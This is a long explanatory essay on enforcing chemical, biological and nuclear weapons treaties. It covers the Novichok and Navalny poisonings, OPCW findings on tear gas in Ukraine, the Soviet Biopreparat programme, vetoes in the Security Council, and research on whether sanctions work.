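In 2018 someone used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to the case, later died from the same poison. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning. Britain and several allies blame the Russian state for both attacks, but Russia denies responsibility.

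In October 2021, 45 members used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about Navalny. Russia replied with its own questions for the OPCW and the Western governments. The answers showed that the two sides disagreed about basic facts, according to Arms Control Today's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. Germany, for example, said the traces on a water bottle from Navalny's hotel room matched those in samples from his body, and told Russia to investigate events on its own territory. The ten-day deadline led to replies but no new evidence. A challenge inspection might not have found any either, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a state could easily move.

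Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026), they alleged that Russia had breached both the chemical and the biological conventions, and they reported the alleged breach to the head of the OPCW. Britain later described the use of epibatidine as "highly likely", which stops short of certainty.

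Russia called the allegations that it poisoned Alexey Navalny "absurd insinuations" and argued that the OPCW could not consider them because the chemical convention did not cover epibatidine (Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*). Its envoy said toxins belonged only under the biological convention, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. That interpretation would benefit Russia because the biological convention has no inspectors.

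The legal argument is weak because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals as those that can kill or harm people through their action on life processes, "regardless of their origin". Its Schedule 1 includes ricin, from castor beans, and saxitoxin, from marine algae.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. Soldiers driven out of a trench by tear gas are easy targets for guns and drones, and an army attacked with it may mistake it for a deadlier chemical and retaliate with one.

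Ukraine asked the OPCW for help in 2024. In each of three reports issued between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the front in the Dnipropetrovsk region. For the first report, two laboratories working independently found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). For the third, they also found very low levels of CS on the frame of a wrecked drone (OPCW, 2025). But the OPCW had no mandate to say who had used the gas (Arms Control Today, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

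After the first report, Russia's foreign ministry accused the OPCW's staff of joining a Ukrainian provocation and criticised how they had collected evidence (TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia* (2024)). Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's head, defended the team's expertise (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024)).

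Ukraine conducted its own investigation into who was responsible for an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, and sent the results to all members of the convention in November 2026. It concluded that a Russian state defence company had made the grenade used in the attack and that the grenade had reached the front through a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The OPCW's staff had advised the investigators and confirmed that the procedures met its standards. That makes the report more credible, but the conclusion about responsibility is still Ukraine's own, and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

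Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 attacks with such munitions. On 25 November, during the members' annual conference, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Britain made the same request, arguing that independent identification was the necessary next step (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

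Russia called the accusations baseless and accused Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent now used as a pesticide. Its envoy said that in July 2025 Russia had also asked the OPCW for technical assistance, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. An OPCW investigation with the power to identify attackers could test both sides' claims, so even governments that distrust the West have a good reason to support creating one.

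So far, other states have penalised Russia outside the convention's penalty procedure. Members have repeatedly voted to keep it off the Executive Council, and Western governments have imposed sanctions. By late 2025 the European Union's sanctions list for chemical weapons offences, which is not limited to Russia, covered 25 people and six companies (Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025)).

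Russia can't veto a suspension of its rights at the OPCW. But Syria was suspended after the OPCW found its air force responsible for chemical attacks and Syria missed the deadline for meeting a formal demand from the Executive Council. No OPCW body has made such a finding against Russia, and without one, Russia's accusers would struggle to win over the governments that abstained even in the vote on Syria.

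### The hidden Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union was one of three states, with the United States and Britain, that held the biological convention's official documents. It joined in 1975 while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

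In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site. For years, some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then visited the city and plotted where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from a military laboratory, in the direction the wind was blowing on 2 April. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. An escape of anthrax spores into the air could explain this pattern,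 but contaminated meat, which the Soviet government had blamed, could not.

Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described its work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme was larger than Western governments had believed.

Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's evidence with Moscow in private to protect Mikhail Gorbachev's position and their other arms negotiations with him. Iklé had predicted this kind of trade-off in 1961. They did not take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

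The Soviet Union allowed British and American experts to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but the visitors left convinced that the country had an offensive programme. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a series of visits to each other's sites, known as the trilateral process. Western teams visited several more Russian civilian facilities, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including pharmaceutical plants.

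The process broke down in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the United States still accuses it of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Private diplomacy won access that the convention could not provide, but only while Russia wanted Western goodwill.

### The failed protocol and the present talks

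Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to give the treaty inspectors. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, let inspectors visit some of them at random, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches.

The United States rejected both the draft and its whole approach in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence quickly. They also feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year without reaching an agreement.

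The American objection was partly right, since a routine visit to a vaccine plant could easily miss a weapons programme or cast suspicion on harmless work. But the 1991 visits suggest that inspectors who already have good information can learn a lot, even from uncooperative hosts. The draft's investigations might have been useful in such cases, even if its random visits were not. Rejecting the text also left members with no independent way to clear a falsely accused state.

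After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. The United States said the laboratories monitored diseases and kept dangerous samples secure. Russia requested a formal consultation among the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which ended in September without agreement. In October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council under the convention and proposed a commission to investigate.

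Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but they had no mandate to investigate the claim.

In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including through measures on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, and a draft package of reforms failed in December 2024 because not all members would accept it. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help to spot inconsistencies in members' reports, but many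 members do not send the reports they already owe. In 2026 the convention still had no formal verification system. The working group can continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

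## What happens when a powerful state blocks action?

Governments have usually responded to small breaches of weapons treaties by consulting, and to large ones by imposing the penalties in the treaty. The main exceptions involve the five permanent members of the Security Council and the states they protect. When one of the five blocks a decision, other governments let the matter drop or try to act without that member.

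### Which breaches lead to penalties

In 1997, Cuba accused an American aircraft of releasing crop-eating insects over the island. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention met for three days but could not establish what had happened. South Korea's unreported nuclear experiments led only to a statement of concern. The responses to Iraq's enrichment programme and Syria's sarin attacks, which were far more serious, followed the treaty procedures. The Soviet biological weapons programme was larger than any of these, but no government took it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

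There are few such cases, and it is often hard to tell whether the size of the breach or the identity of the state mattered more. South Korea's experiments were tiny, but the country was also an American ally. A patron's protection has limits, since Russia could not stop the OPCW's members from suspending Syria.

### The missed deadline for destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its original members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They could request extensions, but not beyond 29 April 2012. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, according to Asada's *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

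Neither Russia nor the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons by the deadline. Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its stock by the end of 2011, according to OPCW figures, which left about 16,000 tonnes. The United States had destroyed 24,924 of its 27,769 tonnes by the deadline, the Arms Control Association reported. The 2,845 tonnes left in the US stock were more than twice the 1,300 tonnes that Syria later declared.

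When the United States asked for its extension in 2006, it warned that it did not expect to meet the new deadline either. Destroying old munitions safely had proved slow and expensive. In 2002, the G8 countries had promised to raise up to $20 billion for a programme that included helping Russia destroy its own.

Members chose to supervise the late states more closely rather than amend the convention to move the deadline or use its penalties. Trapp argues that an amendment would have made the breach look normal, and the Executive Council did not consider penalties a viable option. Under OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), each late state had to submit a plan with a completion date, report on its progress at every regular Council session and invite delegations to see the work. The OPCW's head reported separately, based on what inspectors had seen.

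The decision never described the late states as in breach, and it accepted that the delay was unrelated to their commitment to the convention. Members approved it by 101 votes to one, according to Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Iran voted against it and called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance", without mentioning Russia. It wanted members to acknowledge the breach, report it to the United Nations and set a firm limit on the remaining work. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought the objection had more to do with the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

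That may be true, but Iran was right about the law. The convention allowed no extension past April 2012, and destroying existing weapons is one of its central obligations. Members therefore handled a serious breach the way they usually handle small ones.

No state has a veto at the OPCW, so a veto does not explain this. Power probably had some influence, since few governments wanted a fight with both Moscow and Washington. But weaker states got similar treatment. Libya missed the same deadline after a heating unit failed and a civil war began, and the decision covered it on the same terms. Albania missed its own deadline in 2007, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out, and had not requested an extension. It finished destroying its 16 tonnes within three months and faced no penalty.

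All four states had declared these weapons and let inspectors watch their destruction, whereas Iraq and Syria had hidden theirs. Openness, as well as power, therefore seems to have protected the four. No weak state has held thousands of tonnes for years past the deadline, so we can't know whether other states would have been as patient with one.

The supervision seems to have worked. Russia finished destroying its weapons in September 2017, almost two years behind schedule, and the United States finished in July 2023, two months ahead of schedule. Both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway, so their success is weak evidence that reports and visits would persuade a government to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

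### Naming the attackers in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW inquiry to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for others.

The inquiry's mandate was due to end in November 2017. On 24 October Russia vetoed a renewal that 11 of the 15 Council members had voted for, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later the inquiry held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia rejected the finding and argued that the inquiry needed substantial reform. Russia vetoed another one-year renewal on 16 November. UN News' *Security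 Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* counts this as the tenth time Russia had blocked Council action on Syria. Japan then proposed a compromise that asked the Secretary-General to suggest changes to the inquiry's structure and methods, but that failed too, and the inquiry closed.

The OPCW could still investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who. Its Executive Council could not agree on how to respond to the inquiry's last report. Iran and Russia sponsored a draft that questioned the investigation, and the United States and three other countries sponsored one that blamed Syria.

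The Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018 gave Britain a reason of its own to find another route. In May it and 11 other countries requested a special session of the Conference, in which every member has a vote. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 countries approved the request, meeting the one-third of members required. According to SIPRI, members defeated five amendments before passing Britain's proposal on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, which meant 71 votes.

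OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) told the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered cases where OPCW fact-finders had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the UN inquiry had not reported. The staff formed an Investigation and Identification Team, whose findings on the Ltamenah attacks led to Syria's suspension. In later reports, the team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on Saraqib and Douma, and Islamic State for one on Marea.

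The vote therefore restored attribution, which made a penalty possible, but Russia could still veto Security Council sanctions. The team can't try anyone. The OPCW can't send a case to the International Criminal Court, but it can give its evidence to a UN body that the General Assembly created in 2016, which shares material with national prosecutors. Someone responsible for a Syrian attack could therefore face trial in a country whose courts claim jurisdiction, as Trapp explains, but only if that country can arrest them.

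The new powers are also much narrower outside Syria. Elsewhere, the OPCW can help identify an attacker only when a member is investigating an attack on its own territory and asks for help. Ukraine could therefore involve OPCW experts in its investigation of tear gas attacks. Russia would have to make the request for a poisoning inside Russia, such as Alexei Navalny's.

The vote on attribution made consensus harder to reach on other business. Members had taken most decisions by consensus during the convention's first 15 years, but in late 2018 they had to vote on the budget, which included money for the new team, and passed it by 99 to 27. Their review conference that year ended without an agreed final document, partly because of the dispute over attribution. Russia would probably have opposed any serious action against Syria, so members would have struggled to avoid the dispute without leaving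 the attackers unnamed.

### Monitoring the sanctions on North Korea

From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions and reported to the Security Council. Its eight members included a Russian and a Chinese expert. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, though thirteen Council members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal, which would have let any permanent member end them with a veto. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

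Russia had an obvious interest in less scrutiny because it was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of resolutions it had voted for. In *Russia's veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, a British statement to the Council in April 2026, Young accused Russia of trying to conceal its own violations. He said North Korea had since supplied more than 11,000 troops as well as munitions and missiles. He also counted about 80 North Korean ballistic missile launches since the veto, but these are poor evidence of the effect of closing the panel, because North Korea tested missiles often while the panel existed.

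In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work. They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team combines information from member governments with published material and investigates one subject at a time.

In September 2026 the team reported on North Korean workers abroad. The Security Council had banned countries from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and told them to send existing workers home by 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries. They earned $450 million to $800 million for the North Korean government in 2025, and it took 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. The report shows that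 the practice is large, but its upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower one.

The team's report contains details that other governments can check. It describes North Koreans building military drones at Alabuga, in Russia's Tatarstan region, and a Russian scheme that gives workers student visas. Before publication, the team notified 35 countries and invited them to respond. It included replies that gave substantial new information or described action against the practice.

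This kind of information helps governments that already want to enforce the sanctions. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). Banks and shipping companies there now have a legal reason to avoid the people on the sanctions lists.

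The team's own figures show that this can do little about the main hosts. China has an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of the North Korean workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. Together, they account for more than 98 per cent of the total at either end of the range, and all other countries combined host only about 600 to 1,300. China sent back 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

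The MSMT also lacks the panel's standing. The panel worked for the Security Council, which could ask all UN members to cooperate with it, and its reports were official evidence for adding names to the UN sanctions list. The MSMT has no such backing and can only request cooperation. Even if its evidence persuaded most of the Council, Russia or China could veto a new resolution, as they did in September 2026 when the Council tried to extend the panel on Iran.

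### Export controls without Russia's consent

Experts from the member states draft changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and any member state can block a change. Russia has belonged since the arrangement began in 1996, and Wasil and colleagues report that it has been accused of blocking updates on its own.

The other members could get around the block without a new organisation because each can add items to its own national list. In 2024, countries including Britain, France, Canada and the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technology. They used closely matching technical descriptions so that an exporter refused a licence in one country could not easily supply the same item from another.

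The United States gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls. Its September 2024 rule let companies export many of the newly controlled items without a licence to countries that had done so. In 2025 the European Union added similar items to its common control list, which reduced the differences between its member states' national rules.

This substitute comes closer than the other two to replacing the original, mainly because Wassenaar's decisions were never legally binding. By adopting matching national lists, the countries that make the most advanced equipment can restore most of the coordination among themselves.

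Separate national rules work less well beyond the states that adopt them, because they offer no common text for other countries to follow. An agreed update to the Wassenaar list can influence even countries that took no part in the negotiations. Israel, for example, does not belong to Wassenaar but bases its dual-use controls on the list. National rules can also differ in wording or start on different dates, and a company with factories in several countries may exploit the gaps. They do not bind Russia, which can export what it likes and still veto the next Wassenaar proposal.

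### Are the substitutes legitimate?

Just after the OPCW vote, Kalamanov (2018) set out Russia's objection in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*. He argued that states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without giving the organisation any power to assign blame, and that a majority could not add one without formally amending the treaty. He also argued that assigning blame is part of the power to coerce states, which belongs only to the Security Council. Whatever Russia's motives, the first argument is a serious one for anyone worried about large coalitions rewriting treaties without formal amendment.

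The reply is that the convention already gave the Conference the necessary power. Article VIII lets it make decisions on any matter within the convention's scope and requires it to review compliance. In 2002 members relied on the same article to dismiss the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani. An international tribunal set the dismissal aside because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself, but it accepted that the Conference had broad authority over problems within the convention's scope. In 2011 members also used their general powers to supervise the late destruction of chemical weapons, a procedure the treaty does not contain. Russia benefited from that decision and did not vote against it.

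The precedent is helpful but not conclusive, because the 2011 measures applied to states that had accepted them and the 2018 measures applied to a state that had not. Kalamanov's second argument is weaker, because naming an attacker does not by itself coerce anyone, and governments often do it without asking the Security Council. The team's reports go to the Executive Council and the Conference, which decide what to do.

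The MSMT has a narrower base than the OPCW team. Eighty-two countries voted for the attribution mandate in a meeting open to all the convention's members, whereas the MSMT consists of the United States and ten partners, who appointed themselves. North Korea dismisses their work as part of a hostile policy. The MSMT created no new obligations and is checking compliance with rules that Russia and China approved. But its members choose what to investigate and publish, and no Russian or Chinese expert reviews the draft. Including a country on better terms with Pyongyang would make the findings harder to dismiss, though it might also make some governments more reluctant to share intelligence.

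National export controls need less international approval because every government may decide what leaves its territory. But critics have long complained that supplier countries act as a cartel. Matching control lists drawn up outside the Wassenaar Arrangement strengthen that complaint, because the countries writing them are a smaller and more closely allied group. A supplier can partly answer it by publishing its criteria and applying them to friends as well as rivals. However, the American licence exemption favours countries that adopt the same controls, and most of those are already friends of the United States.

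## Do sanctions or military strikes stop a weapons programme?

Governments that can't agree on a collective penalty can still act alone, by cutting off trade and aid or by bombing the sites they fear. Sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way. The threat of sanctions has probably kept some states from starting one, although nobody can count those states directly. Military strikes have delayed programmes, but in the best-studied case, Iraq, the attack also led the government to begin a larger and more secret one.

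### The programmes that never began

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studied the decline. Miller attributes most of the decline to the threat of American sanctions. In 1976 Congress passed the first of several laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside agreed safeguards. Presidents could still make exceptions, but a government planning a bomb now had to assume it might lose American support.

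Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested this idea on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He assumes that leaders consider the likely penalties before they start a programme. A believable threat therefore deters countries that rely on the United States for trade, aid or troops, because they have a lot to lose, while countries with few American ties go ahead. As a result, the United States imposes sanctions mainly on the countries least hurt by them.

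If this is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged weapons programmes more after the late 1970s than before. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) found that dependent countries had been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the sanctions laws were passed, and that this deterrent effect largely accounted for the worldwide decline.

Sanctions the United States actually imposed did much worse. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts three successes in 22 cases, about 14 per cent. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of four scholars' reviews of the book and Miller's reply, lists South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea among the failures.

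Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the target government had underestimated their likelihood or severity. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the new laws and did not expect the United States to penalise them. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave in after sanctions proved broader or more costly than they had expected. Iraq had also just lost a war, so sanctions alone do not explain its decision.

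### Why the success rate misleads

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose understates how well the policy works, because the states that face sanctions are systematically the most determined ones. This is a selection effect. In a hypothetical group of 20 states that would all build a bomb if they faced no threat of sanctions, suppose the threat deters 15, the other five go ahead, and sanctions then stop one of them. The imposed sanctions succeed in only one case out of five, but the policy as a whole prevents 16 of the 20 bombs, a success rate of 80 per cent.

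The observed success rate can fall as the policy improves. If a more believable threat deterred 17 states and sanctions stopped none of the remaining three, the observed rate would drop to zero, even though the policy would have prevented one more bomb than before. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares the mistake of relying on this rate to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

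The example assumes that all 20 states wanted a bomb, which no researcher can know about real states. If ten of the 15 states that stayed out had never wanted one, sanctions would have prevented six bombs out of a possible ten. If none of the 15 had wanted one, sanctions would have prevented only one out of five. In either case, an observer would see 15 states without programmes and one success among the five under sanctions. The observer therefore couldn't conclude from the low success rate that sanctions are useless, or from the large number of states without bombs that they work. Miller needs separate evidence that the threat of sanctions changed governments' decisions, so his case depends heavily on the timing of the decline and on which countries it affected.

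### Other explanations for the decline

The NPT took effect in 1970 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed a few years later, in the same decade as the sanctions laws. Fuhrmann points out that the years after the treaty overlap so much with the years after the laws that their effects would be hard to separate in a statistical model. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, makes a similar point about the suppliers' controls.

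Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT was in force but the laws were not. In a model that includes both NPT membership and dependence on the United States, each significantly reduces the odds that a country will seek the bomb. He also argues that export controls should have hindered the Soviet Union's friends as well as America's, because Moscow belonged to the suppliers' group too. Yet the countries that stopped launching new programmes were those firmly aligned with the United States.

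That is a good answer on export controls, but American protection may also discourage dependent countries from seeking a bomb. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, whose presence gives a country more to lose and also protects it from attack. A protected country has less need for a bomb, whatever the penalty. Protection can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea had American troops when it began its programme, although the United States had just withdrawn some of them. Writing later about American allies in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, Miller (2024) credits "a combination of coercion and reassurance".

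Macdonald also wanted more evidence of what the threatened governments were thinking. Miller often infers from a government's retreat that it believed the threat. But Taiwan may have believed earlier American threats and continued anyway, either because it feared Washington would abandon it regardless or because it hoped to keep the work secret. Miller accepts the criticism and blames a shortage of declassified documents and his own limited foreign-language skills.

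The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat of sanctions was as consistent as Miller suggests. President Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep nuclear fuel going to India, and the United States overlooked Pakistan's programme when it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller acknowledges the exceptions but argues that American policy still became much stricter. Before 1964 Washington rarely threatened sanctions, and it gave nuclear help to Britain and considered giving it to France. Sarkar's objection is strongest for countries that Washington badly needed, because they could reasonably expect an exception like the one Pakistan received while building the bomb.

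Sarkar adds that the United States struggled to control its European allies' nuclear exports in the 1970s. Before 1980, those allies supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Israel, Pakistan and Iraq. Miller knows of no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards, and takes this as a sign that American pressure on suppliers eventually worked too.

The threat of sanctions may have made it safer for civilian nuclear power to spread. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. These programmes attract monitoring that can expose secret work, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions. This finding supports the basic bargain of the NPT, but the threat of sanctions does not stop a country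 such as Iran, which endures them and continues its programme.

### What UN sanctions achieve

The UN has a wider record, because the Security Council imposes sanctions for many purposes besides stopping weapons programmes. Since 1994 all its sanctions have been targeted: they freeze particular people's assets or ban particular goods rather than cutting off a whole economy. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied every UN case between 1991 and 2014. *Targeted Sanctions*, from the Graduate Institute, Geneva, reports that the group divided 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes to judge each period of a long dispute separately.

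The group also separated three aims of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by making forbidden activities harder, and to signal that it has broken an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, report that UN sanctions succeeded 10 per cent of the time at coercing and 27 per cent at constraining or signalling.

By this standard, sanctions may achieve something even if the target never gives in. Eckert (2016), a member of the consortium, told a US Senate committee in *Statement for the Record* that the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea were mainly meant to limit their access to goods, technology and money. That is a reasonable aim, but governments can also cite it as their goal once coercion has failed. To show that sanctions constrained a programme, they would need evidence that it grew more slowly than it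 otherwise would have, and Iran's programme expanded rapidly under UN sanctions.

The 10 per cent figure is also a poor estimate of how likely sanctions are to work against a nuclear programme. Only 11 per cent of the episodes, or about seven, concerned the spread of weapons, while 59 per cent concerned armed conflicts. The UN also never relied on sanctions alone. According to Eckert, negotiations were under way in more than 95 per cent of episodes, and some form of military force was in use in 52 per cent. So it is hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed to any success.

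In a larger database at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which covers almost 200 sanctions cases by various governments and organisations, the success rate is about one in three. It rises to nearly half when trade with the countries imposing the sanctions made up more than a tenth of the target's economy. This fits Miller's claim about dependence.

Sanctions also tend to work early or not at all. About 40 per cent of the successes came in the first year, while more than 60 per cent of the failures lasted over three years. Biersteker and van Bergeijk explain that a target gradually finds new suppliers and moves workers into other industries. Part of the pattern, though, arises because governments lift sanctions that have worked, so those still in place after many years are mostly the ones that haven't.

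### Believable relief

Sanctions give a government a reason to change course only if it expects that doing so will end them. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, notes that American threats of all kinds have succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how they are counted. He thinks many fail because the target expects to be punished whether or not it complies. In what he calls the assurance dilemma, the steps that make a threat believable also make the promise of relief less believable.

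Harsher sanctions can fail where milder ones would work if they make relief look less likely. Suppose a government values its weapons programme at 10 and puts the harm from sanctions at 40. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that giving up the programme will end the sanctions, it expects to avoid 12 in harm, which is more than the programme is worth, so it gives the programme up. Now suppose the other side had raised the harm to 60 through laws and speeches that made relief look half as likely. The government would expect to avoid only 60 × 0.15 = 9, so it would keep the programme.

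Pauly gives several reasons why a target may distrust an offer of relief. It often faces other demands, for instance over terrorism or human rights, and may expect the same sanctions to continue because of those. It may face a second adversary that can punish it independently, as Iran faces both the United States and Israel. Confessing to secret work may also only invite new demands. Pauly recommends that the coercing state tie each penalty to one demand, control allies and domestic opponents who might spoil the deal, and tell the target what it already knows, so that a confession gives less away.

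Libya is the best-known example of a country that agreed to give up its weapons programmes in return for relief from sanctions. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British experts removed the nuclear equipment, much of which Libya had bought from A. Q. Khan's network and never assembled. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

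Sanctions had helped to bring Gaddafi to that point. The UN had imposed them in 1992 to make him hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Biersteker and van Bergeijk attribute a diplomatic breakthrough later that decade to the promise to suspend them. But the United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003, and that October Western governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi therefore had reason to fear an attack and knew that his programme was no longer secret. The evidence can't show how much each pressure influenced him.

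In 2011 Gaddafi used violence against an uprising in Libya, and NATO aircraft intervened in response, under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. He had enjoyed years of sanctions relief in return for disarming, but a government considering a similar deal may care less about why NATO intervened than about how he died. As early as March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry was arguing that the West had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it.

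In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller warned that the United States kept punishing governments after they had made concessions. This concerned him more than how often it used sanctions. Besides Libya, his examples are Iraq, which disarmed but remained under sanctions and was then invaded; North Korea, which waited a long time for the benefits of the Agreed Framework; and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

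Iran's is the clearest of these cases because the main evidence of compliance came from the IAEA. Iraq and North Korea are weaker cases because Iraq obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s, which made its disarmament hard to confirm, and North Korea had a secret enrichment programme.

Miller suggests involving Congress earlier in such deals, so that a later president or Congress has less reason to undo them. He would also encourage companies to resume trade with the country through government export credits and clearer legal guidance, and would sometimes lift sanctions unrelated to the nuclear dispute. Bell et al. (2023) likewise trace the credibility of past American promises to domestic consensus on nuclear policy. Procedural changes cannot easily restore that consensus. Congress had a formal chance to review the Iran deal in 2015, and the next president still abandoned it.

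### Osirak and other attacks on nuclear sites

A government that doubts sanctions will work may try to destroy the programme instead. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

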